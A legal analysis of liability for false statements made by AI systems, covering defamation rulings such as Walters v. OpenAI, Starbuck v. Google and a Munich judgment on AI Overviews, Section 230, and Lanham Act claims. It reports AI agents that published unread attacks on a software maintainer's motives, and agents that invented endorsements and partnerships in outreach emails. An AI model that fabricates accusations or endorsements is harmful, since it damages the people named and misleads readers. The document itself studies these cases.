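In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. Riehl then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after repeated requests it produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

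Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the case but granted summary judgment to OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Judge Tracie Cason gave three independent grounds for the ruling.

Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and had no information after a certain date, and OpenAI warned of errors in its terms. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", according to the order, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

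Walters also failed to prove fault. He produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while OpenAI's expert gave uncontradicted testimony that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error however much care it took. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights. He therefore had to prove actual malice, which requires at least recklessness, a higher standard than the negligence he had failed to prove.

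The last ground was harm. Walters admitted in testimony that the output had not damaged him, which defeated any presumption of damage. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires, and had not proved actual malice.

Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* adds that the claim failed for lack of publication, but neither Loeb & Loeb nor Goldman lists this ground. It would also be a strange reason, since Riehl read the accusation and was not its subject.

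Goldman, a law professor who considers the lawsuit hopeless, warns against drawing broad lessons from it, partly because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard of care. Such a company will usually meet that standard, but a smaller developer may not. Cason rejected the idea that releasing an imperfect model is careless in itself, but the ruling leaves a narrower negligence claim open. A better-prepared claimant could identify a specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken and bring an expert to support it.

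### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google long before suing. According to Adams's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Starbuck discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. Starbuck posted again that month, and the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

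The 22 statements Starbuck is suing over date from two days after the second letter to 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor, and four place him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others attribute to him a conviction for assault, a nonexistent ex-wife, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. The Bard statements are only background to the case, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes it as being about Bard.

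On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's claim. At this stage, a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a win. Delaware's test is especially easy to meet because success need only be possible, while US federal courts apply the somewhat stricter test of whether a claim is plausible. Adams's holdings therefore give little indication of whether Starbuck will win.

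Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else saw the statements. Starbuck relied partly on the chatbot's statement to him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that Starbuck could not accuse the chatbot of constant falsehood and then rely on what it said. Adams held that the figure might be right and that the court could not assume it was wrong before seeing evidence. The figure may well be another hallucination, because a model cannot count other people's conversations unless the software around it supplies the records. Starbuck also described two people who had approached him about things a Google AI product had told them, and Adams did not require him to name them yet.

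Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice was the letters to the legal department. Adams had not seen them, but found it possible that they listed the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Gemini's output, who then did nothing. Starbuck also alleged that the chatbot had produced an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but let it stand until the parties had exchanged evidence. The X posts about Bard were also some evidence of actual malice, since Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

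On damages, Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives. Tennessee does not presume harm, but it accepts emotional distress as harm, so Adams found that Starbuck's account of fearing an attack on his family was enough. The claim survived under either state's law, so Adams did not have to choose between them.

Google had relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams gave several reasons why it did not help. Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, including evidence of what Riehl had seen, while nobody had yet shown what warnings Gemini's users saw. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Walters had never told OpenAI about the problem, whereas Starbuck alleged repeated complaints. Whether AI output can be defamatory remains open, because Google accepted that it can for this motion only and Adams expressly took no position.

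A federal court ruling suggests that such a claim can survive without Delaware's lenient rules. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included the claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an expanded complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them.

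### Wolf River Electric and customers who believed the claim

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence that Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers explained that they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

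If Wolf River can prove that real readers took the output as fact and that it lost business as a result, two of the grounds in *Walters* would not apply. A regional contractor is also less likely than a national broadcaster to be a public figure, so carelessness might be enough. But no court has tested any of this in the proceedings reported so far. Google moved the case to federal court, and the latest step reported in *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, is Wolf River's July 2025 request to send it back to state court.

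### The argument that nobody was at fault

These cases involve chatbots, which produce a new answer each time someone asks. An agent might send a false statement once, to one person, and move on. For public figures in the United States, this gives the people behind the agent a neat argument:

1. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
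2. Knowledge and recklessness are states of mind. In a company, as Adams explains, they must belong to the people responsible for the publication.
3. The agent wrote and sent the statement before any person had seen it.
4. Therefore nobody had the required state of mind, and the claim fails.

Wei and colleagues' courtroom model could sometimes detect its own fabrications, but evidence about the model is not enough for the claimant to succeed, because a model is not one of the responsible people in the second step.

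The third step is weaker, because it describes only the moment of first publication. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh tentatively argues that a company may have actual malice if it refuses to act after being notified of a particular falsehood. Goldberg, a tort scholar who reviewed the article, finds most of it persuasive but thinks the prospects for liability are less grim than Volokh supposes. Notice is central to Starbuck's case, and it also matters in some cases involving agents. Suppose Sonnet 4.5's email to GiveDirectly had accused Heifer of fraud and Heifer had complained to the organisers. The organisers could no longer have claimed ignorance if they then let the agents keep sending the accusation.

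However, notice does little to prove fault for the first email, which was sent before the deployer received it. Fault is also harder to prove when the deployer leaves a post online after a complaint than when it sends a new one, because American courts generally look at what the defendant knew when it published. As Adams notes, refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice, but it is difficult to infer an earlier state of mind if the deployer really had not read the post.

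A deployer might be reckless even before anyone complains. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant in fact had serious doubts about the truth of the publication. Knowing that all language models sometimes make mistakes is unlikely to meet that test. In *Walters*, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output would "probably be false", and most of ChatGPT's answers presumably were not false. The AI Village emails were different, because most of them contained errors. A deployer who had read that agent's sent emails and let it continue would have good reason to think that the next email would contain a falsehood, even without knowing which statement would be false. However, a court might require doubts about the specific statement, in which case this argument would fail.

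The first step of the argument is false for private claimants, who usually need to prove only negligence. Volokh, in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, compares a careless AI company to the maker of a badly designed product. Design cases often depend on whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury, so a company can be liable without having foreseen the exact false statement. The claimant could point to software that holds back any message accusing a named person of wrongdoing, and argue that a reasonable publisher would have used it. Cason's objection to strict liability does not defeat this negligence claim, because a defendant who had taken the precaution would not be liable even if a false statement got through.

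A defendant who was only negligent may owe very little. On a matter of public concern, a claimant must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages, so someone who lost no customers and no job may spend more on a lawsuit than they recover. In England, claimants do not have to prove fault at all, even if they are celebrities.

### Could Shambaugh sue over the agent's post?

The posts about Shambaugh identified him and reached many readers, so reference and publication would be fairly easy to prove. Meaning would be harder, because much of the attack was about his motives.

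American law has no blanket exemption for opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement such as "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" can still imply a false fact. But courts tend to protect a conclusion when the writer sets out accurate facts and lets readers judge for themselves. The agent wrote "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" in the discussion where Shambaugh had rejected the change, so anybody there could read his reasons and disagree with the agent. The suggestion that he felt "threatened by AI" is also an interpretation of his conduct. A court would probably treat both as opinion.

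Shambaugh's better claim concerns the factual hallucinations he says the posts contained. If the agent had invented a rejected contributor or a past code change to accuse him of hypocrisy, he could use the project's records to prove the statement false. He would also have to show that the falsehood was damaging. A wrong date for a code change would not be enough, but an invented change that made him look like a hypocrite might be. An invented fact can also undermine an opinion based on it, because readers can no longer judge the opinion for themselves.

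Fault looks easier to prove here than in *Walters*. Shambaugh is probably a private figure, because American courts do not let defendants turn someone into a public figure by attacking them. By the deployer's own account, the agent was instructed to blog often and to respond without asking, and its character file contained nothing about checking facts. An expert for the claimant could easily describe a more careful arrangement. If Shambaugh did have to prove actual malice, the deployer's statement that they had not read the attack before publication would be a serious obstacle. The six days the agent kept running would help him only if the deployer had by then learned which facts were wrong. The agent passed on negative reactions, but the deployer may have learned from them only that people disliked the tone.

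In England, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. When the defendant published someone else's statement, it fails instead if the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the author did not hold the opinion. Here the deployer apparently had no view of Shambaugh's motives, and the author was software, which may have no opinions. Canada's Supreme Court used a more objective test in *WIC Radio v Simpson* (2008), asking whether anyone could honestly express the opinion on the proved facts. A Canadian deployer might therefore keep a defence that an English one would lose, which is the kind of difference Wills has in mind.

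### Disclaimers that the reader never saw

OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters* because they made it less reasonable for Riehl to take the output as fact and were evidence that OpenAI had been careful. When an agent publishes the text, such warnings can have one of these effects without the other.

A warning cannot change what a statement means to someone who has not seen the warning. People who read "the Scott Shambaugh story" had not accepted ChatGPT's terms of use or seen a notice under a chat box. Many knew that an AI had written the post, but Riehl knew much more. He had just watched ChatGPT summarise a document that it had said it could not open, and he had the real complaint to compare. AEI, an American think tank, concludes from *Walters* that a claimant would have a better chance against a newspaper that repeats false AI output than against the company whose model produced it.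 Although the newspaper probably had an editor, a deployer whose agent publishes directly is otherwise in much the same position.

The same warning can still help the developer argue that it was not at fault, while making the deployer's position worse. Under OpenAI's terms, as AEI quotes them, "you must evaluate Output for accuracy". A deployer who accepted those terms and then let an agent publish unread text has ignored an explicit instruction, and a claimant could use this as evidence of carelessness.

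The deployer could add a line to every email, such as "An AI wrote this message, and it may contain mistakes", but whether that would be enough is part of an older dispute about chatbots. The law professor Orin Kerr doubted that anyone who had tried ChatGPT could take its output as accurate. Volokh replies that readers can know there is a risk of error and still think worse of the person described. He adds that a disclaimer cannot work as a waiver, because even if users give up their own rights, the person defamed has agreed to nothing. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters made a similar point in his lawsuit, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Connor, a journalist at Deutsche Welle, reports that a Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to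 trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

Volokh's argument is stronger where agents are concerned. For Wolf River's customers, even a small risk that the company had cheated people was enough reason to cancel when another contractor was available. A clinic choosing between two suppliers could reason the same way after receiving an email, even if it had a disclaimer at the bottom. The disclaimer may also get lost when the text is repeated elsewhere. Shambaugh imagines a future employer consulting a chatbot, which could repeat the agent's accusation and omit any warning that came with it.

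## Whether AI output is a company's own statement

If a chatbot repeated MJ Rathbun's accusations to Shambaugh's future employer, the company running the chatbot could deny that the words were its own. If a court agreed, it might never consider what the words meant or whether the company was at fault.

The denial depends on the difference between a speaker and an intermediary. A speaker puts a statement forward as their own, as a newspaper does with its articles. An intermediary carries or displays what other people have said, as a web host does with its customers' pages. Legislators and judges treat intermediaries more leniently because a host can't check millions of pages that it didn't write, and if it were liable for all of them, it would probably delete anything that attracted a complaint. And the injured person can still sue the author.

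Generated text fits this scheme badly. It often draws on other people's writing, as a search result does, but its wording is new and it sometimes makes claims that its sources don't. If the company running the model counts only as an intermediary, a false sentence may have no author.

### The publisher and somebody else's scam

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A search six days later produced a similar answer. Between them, the two overviews contained claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place and kept changing its name.

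The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different business. The article did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary, which sells books under the GeraMond name. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), none of the linked pages connected either firm with the dubious companies in the overviews.

The firms' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts.

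On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The firms had asked for a preliminary injunction, not damages. A German court can order someone to stop infringing another's rights without finding fault, so the judges did not have to establish what anyone at Google knew. What Google knew is a central issue in Starbuck's case.

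### Why the judges attributed the text to Google

German law distinguishes direct from indirect "interferers" with a right. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a conventional search engine is an indirect interferer, liable only once someone has notified it of a manifest infringement. Google claimed the same treatment for AI Overviews, arguing that it merely displayed other people's information automatically.

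The Munich judges held that Google was a direct interferer because the text of the overviews was its own. The overviews answered the query, arranged the material under new headings and gave readers advice, in wording and a structure that the linked pages did not contain. Some of their claims appeared in no source. Google had also introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

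The invented connection is the strongest of these reasons, since no outside author was responsible for it. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about poor service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The judges also held that Google had adopted such complaints by rewording them and therefore had to prove them true, which a few reviews by unknown users could not do. A review portal, by contrast, has no duty to check those reviews until someone reports a violation, so a company can lose this protection if it rewords a complaint instead of just displaying it.

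Both sides cited earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court ruled that search engines have no general duty to check their results, because people could not use the internet without them and the operators have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges replied that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so an overview is a convenience. Google can also check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. In 2013 the Federal Court had considered autocomplete suggestions to be Google's own content but still held that Google was liable for them only after it had been notified. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggestion because it gives an answer.

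They also worried that the publisher might have no remedy against anybody if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publisher could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages over a claim they had never made.

Google could lose even if an appeal court decides that the text was not its own. The judges considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint, and noted that it had failed to do so after the firms complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty to check may matter more to search companies than whose words they were, because the judges refused to limit it to obvious violations.

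#### Links, free speech and the appeal

At the hearing, Google argued that users can check an overview against its links and know that they need to. The judges answered with a rule from press law that a publisher can be liable for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, whatever the article inside adds, because some people read only the front page. An overview also makes sense by itself. The judges found no hint in it that the content might be unreliable, so they evidently did not consider the heading "Overview with AI" a sufficient warning. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

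Even readers who follow the links in Google's AI Overviews would often be unable to tell a correct answer from an invented one. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that the linked sources did not support 56 per cent of the overviews' correct answers.

The free speech argument concerned the phrase about dubious business practices, which the judges classified as opinion. German law normally protects opinions strongly, even unreasonable ones. The judges accepted that Google could invoke this protection but gave it little weight, because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction and because AI search is mainly a commercial service. The opinion also rested on a false claim that the company was connected with the other companies, which alone might have been enough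 to defeat the argument. The point about conviction could apply well beyond this case, including to MJ Rathbun's theories about Shambaugh's motives if, as the deployer says, no person read them before publication.

Google won on two points. One was a claim that the firms worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the firms had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not cover it. The statement did deny any link with the dubious companies, and the judges banned the claim that such a link existed. An organisation that objects to a harmless-sounding claim about a relationship may therefore need evidence that the relationship does not exist.

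The ruling was not final in June. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said on 12 June that it planned to appeal, and that it described the errors as "specific and narrow". The Decoder's article reports only a plan to appeal, although its headline, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, suggests that Google had already done so.

### Hamburg's order about Grok

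Google showed its overview to people who searched for the publisher. Grok's false claim about the campaigning association Campact is more like an agent's output because it was a public post. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, with a "high share" of federal funds. Campact denied receiving any. In LG Hamburg (2025), an order of 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court barred Grok's developer, xAI, from repeating the claim.

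The judges held that xAI was responsible for the posts because it operated the Grok account, and that it had in any case adopted them by presenting them there. They did not accept that readers discount a post because an AI wrote it. Grok's own output described its statements as based on facts, so readers would, if anything, give them more weight.

The Hamburg order is weak authority because its reasoning on attribution is only two sentences long, the court held no hearing, and xAI offered nothing to show that the claim was true. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported that xAI could still challenge the order and that the main proceedings were pending. However, the judges' reason fits AI agents better than much of the Munich ruling does, because a deployer who rents a model doesn't control its algorithms but does control the account that publishes the text.

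### A contrary ruling from Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a very different view of AI Overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks when Google's AI features named cheap imitations of the company's perfumes to users who asked for them. The judges rejected the claim. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that Google does not steer the answer, which depends on what other people have published.

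SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, considers the two rulings compatible. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The overviews in the Berlin case also stayed close to their sources, whereas those in the Munich case contained an invented connection. These differences explain why one claimant won and the other lost, but the courts' reasoning still conflicts, and an appeal court would struggle to accept both accounts of Google's influence. The Munich judges held Google responsible because it alone could influence the system, while the Berlin judges thought it had no decisive influence over the content.

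The Berlin judges did not have to decide what Google must do after receiving a complaint, because the perfume company had expressly declined to argue that Google ignored one. The ruling therefore also decides less than some reports suggest. The Decoder, for example, describes it as giving Google the limited liability of an indirect contributor.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because companies liable for every generated sentence might suppress too much. That concern is serious when an overview accurately summarises a newspaper's criticism of a company, but much weaker when the model has invented the criticism, since the public loses nothing if Google removes it.

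Two other German courts lean towards the Munich court's view. In September 2025, PPC Land reports, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because the text, read as a whole, was not false. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar position under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno thinks the German courts are converging, but does not discuss the Berlin case.

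### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A website is therefore immune for a comment that a visitor wrote but not for one that its own staff wrote.

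American immunity is stronger than the protection German law gives search engines. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone has told it about a defamatory post. Whether AI output qualifies depends mainly on the word "another" in Section 230, which covers information provided by "another information content provider".

#### The argument for immunity

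Models learn from other people's writing and respond to a user's prompt, so a company can describe its model as a tool for rearranging outside information. The statute partly supports this view because it covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. Supporters also argue that AI companies, like search engines, handle too many requests to check every answer.

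Courts have protected automated processing even when it created a false impression. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text from two neighbouring court cases, so a man's name appeared beside words about indecency with a child. He had nothing to do with the indecency case. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune. The error resembles the one in Munich, where software also connected a name with somebody else's wrongdoing.

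#### The argument against immunity

In *O'Kroley*, other people had written every word, but the embezzlement accusation against Walters came from neither the real lawsuit nor Riehl's request for a summary. A company that offers software to digest content can claim immunity only for information that comes from someone else.

A company can also lose immunity by being partly responsible for the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for shared housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. An appeals court denied the website immunity for those answers because the website had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. A model that writes an accusation contributes more to the content than a form with compulsory questions does.

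Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from liability for false claims their systems generate. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. During the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, because generating content goes beyond digesting it, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

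The argument against immunity is clearly better than the argument for it when a model hallucinates a claim. It is weaker when a user types "My dentist steals from patients" and asks the model to improve the grammar, because the user wrote the accusation.

The two leading American rulings on chatbots do not settle whether AI output is a company's own statement. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion in Starbuck's case, so the July 2026 decision does not resolve the question, and none of the three grounds in *Walters* involved Section 230.

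Some members of Congress have tried to settle the question. A 2023 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 entirely two years after enactment. Repeal would also end protection for companies that only host what others write.

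### A search summary, an agent's post and its host

Suppose a search engine's AI summary contains the sentence "Firm X defrauds dentists." If the accusation appears on a linked page, the search company can argue in the United States that somebody else provided the information, and its argument is strongest if the summary quotes the page. In Germany, the Munich judges would hold the company responsible for rewording the accusation, while the Berlin judges might still treat the summary as a search result. If the linked page is about a different firm, the search company's position is weak in both countries.

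If an agent writes the same sentence on its deployer's website, the deployer probably shares responsibility for creating the text, because it chose the agent's goal, instructions and website. The deployer might argue that the information came from the model's developer. Section 230 protects users as well as companies, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. But the developer did not write an article about Firm X for the deployer to repost. The deployer also can't easily name the agent as the other provider, because the definition requires a "person or entity" and an agent has no legal existence of its own. Immunity is more likely if the agent publishes a review that a real customer wrote.

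The Hamburg order suggests the same answer in Germany, because the deployer runs the website just as xAI ran the Grok account. That makes the deployer the speaker, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

The company that hosts the website, by contrast, did not choose the subject, set up the agent or produce the words, and it probably stores thousands of other sites. To the host, the deployer is another content provider, whether a person or software wrote the page. In the United States, Section 230 would normally protect the host even after Firm X complained.

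In the European Union, the Digital Services Act shields a host from liability for what a customer stores, unless the host knows that the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. The Munich judges refused Google this exemption because Google was not merely storing someone else's text. A court may still order a host that qualifies to remove the page. In *Russmedia* (2025), an anonymous user had posted an advertisement on an online marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice held that the marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its data protection duties.

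Protecting the host makes most sense when Firm X can sue the deployer instead. MJ Rathbun's deployer was anonymous, so Shambaugh could have faced much the same gap that worried the Munich judges. Under English law, a website operator has a defence to defamation if it did not post the statement itself, but it may lose that defence if the claimant cannot identify who posted the statement and the operator ignores a proper complaint.

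A host can also become a speaker by adding its own text. If a social network's AI placed the summary "Firm X accused of fraud" above the agent's post, the network might still be protected from liability for the post but would have a much weaker claim to protection for the summary.

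## Invented partnerships, sponsorships and endorsements

Most of the claims agents have invented about partnerships, sponsorships and endorsements are flattering, so defamation law rarely covers them. Heifer International's main complaint would be that the AI Village agents used its name without permission. Other charities trust Heifer's judgement, and the agents used that trust to promote a tool Heifer had turned down.

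Invented partnerships and endorsements are generally not defamatory unless they link the subject to something discreditable, as in *Tolley v Fry*. An email claiming that Heifer had partnered with a lender known for cheating poor borrowers would badly damage its reputation. Organisations that depend on being seen as independent are also vulnerable. If an agent claimed that a product-review site had praised a mattress because the manufacturer sponsored the site, readers might think the site corrupt. Trademark, advertising and consumer protection laws are better suited than defamation to ordinary invented praise, and most of them apply even if nobody knew that the claim was false.

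### Two claims under the Lanham Act

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main American trademark statute, appears in the U.S. Code under the title *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*. It creates two separate claims that make a person liable for certain false or misleading representations in commerce about goods or services.

A business is liable for false association if its words are likely to confuse people about its "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else, or about whether someone else sponsors or approves its products. Examples are "Firm X is our partner" (affiliation) and "Firm X recommends our software" (approval). To sue, Firm X needs a name that customers recognise, but not a registered trademark. It can sue before anyone has been misled.

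A false advertising claim requires the defendant to have misrepresented the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods, services or commercial activities in commercial advertising or promotion. Courts also require that the statement be material, meaning likely to influence a buyer, and that it has caused or is likely to cause commercial injury. "Firm X is our partner" fits this claim poorly because a clinic learns nothing definite about the software from it. A false statement that Firm X tested the software for a year and found no errors would fit well, and could support both claims.

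#### Who may sue

The statute lets "any person" who expects to be damaged sue, but the Supreme Court narrowed this in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Lexmark sold printers and toner cartridges, and Static Control made chips that other companies used to refurbish those cartridges. Lexmark allegedly told those companies that using the chips was illegal. The Court let Static Control sue for false advertising even though the two firms did not compete directly. The Court required a claimant to have a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and an injury that flows directly from the deception, which usually means that deceived customers stopped buying from it.

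A rival maker of appointment software could meet both conditions if it lost clinics because of an invented endorsement. A clinic that bought the falsely endorsed software could not, because the Court excluded customers who have merely bought a disappointing product.

*Lexmark* was a false advertising case, and the Court did not decide whether the same conditions apply to false association. A federal appeals court applied the first condition to both kinds of claim in *Belmora v. Bayer* (2016). If other courts agree, a charity will have to show that its interest is commercial. It could argue that donors rely on charities' names when choosing between them, but the argument is weaker for a small association that raises no money from the public.

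A false claim of partnership can harm a business by diverting its customers. *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a dispute between Cedar, which ran a home for older people, and Caring, a referral service. Cedar complained that Caring's page about the home falsely implied that it belonged to Caring's network. People who clicked to request a tour reached Caring's staff, who directed them to homes that were in the network. The court refused to dismiss Cedar's claim, although some of its remarks on false association worried Tushnet. An agent that invents a partnership with Firm X could do similar damage if clinics contacted the deployer instead of Firm X.

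#### How many people must receive the claim

Only the false advertising claim requires "commercial advertising or promotion". Courts have taken this to mean that the defendant must spread the statement widely enough to reach the relevant buyers. In *Fashion Boutique v. Fendi* (2002), a shop that sold Fendi products proved that Fendi staff had made 27 disparaging remarks, but the appeals court held that this was too few in a market with thousands of customers. The number needed depends on the size of the market. In *Coastal Abstract v. First American* (1999), another appeals court observed that a presentation to a single buyer may be enough when there are few potential buyers. An email to one clinic is therefore unlikely to count as advertising, but an email to one of the five hospital groups that buy a specialised scanner might.

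The statute sets no minimum audience for false association. A claimant must still show that an appreciable number of people are likely to be confused, and a court might doubt this if only one person received the email. The claimant would also have trouble proving any loss in that case.

#### Whether anyone must have intended it

Neither claim requires intent, so a defendant can't defeat it by arguing that nobody was at fault, as can happen with a public figure's defamation claim. The difference exists partly because the US Constitution gives false commercial advertising almost no protection, which left Congress free to make businesses liable for honest mistakes.

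State of mind does matter to the remedy. In *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), the Supreme Court held that trademark claimants can recover a defendant's profits without proving wilful infringement, but that the defendant's mental state remains an important consideration. A deployer who never saw the email may therefore pay less than one who read and approved it.

### Publishers and articles they never wrote

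The closest rulings on AI output come from lawsuits in which publishers complain that chatbots invent text and attribute it to them. This resembles an invented endorsement because the publisher's name makes readers trust something the publisher never approved.

Fourteen publishers, including the publisher of the Guardian, are suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose Command models can look up web pages before they answer. According to the complaint, when a user turns this feature off and requests a particular article, Command often makes up the whole text and presents it under the publisher's name. Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, allowed the trademark infringement and false association claims to proceed.

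Cohere argued that it did not use the names in commerce, since customers pay for access to the model and each answer goes to one user. McMahon replied that Cohere offers a free trial to attract paying customers, and that people using the trial see the publishers' names. The invented articles could also divert readers and subscriptions. A sales agent's email would meet the commerce requirement more easily, because it is an advertisement.

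Cohere also objected that the publishers, whose examples came from their own investigators, had not identified one real person who was confused. McMahon held that the examples were enough at this stage and that confusion was plausible, partly because the publishers had publicly announced licences with other AI companies. Users might therefore assume that Cohere had one too. By the same logic, an invented partnership is more likely to mislead people in an industry where real partnerships of that kind are common.

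McMahon relied heavily on Command's display of names indistinguishable from the publishers' trademarks. Courts normally weigh several factors to decide whether two similar names will confuse buyers, but she considered this unnecessary when the names are identical. That shortcut makes sense for a fake article under a newspaper's name. Courts would go too far if they applied it to every sentence that names a company, because "We do not work with Firm X" contains the identical name and misleads nobody.

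The court decided only that the alleged facts could support a claim. The parties have since begun exchanging evidence. Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their rules on using AI in newsrooms.

#### Invented praise from Wirecutter

A suit against the AI search company Perplexity comes closer to an invented endorsement. The New York Times alleges that Perplexity displays fabricated content beside the Times's trademarks and omits parts of real articles without disclosing this. The Times gives two specific examples of hallucination: Perplexity allegedly claimed, falsely, that the newspaper's product-review site, Wirecutter, had praised a product, and attributed invented content to its sports publication, The Athletic.

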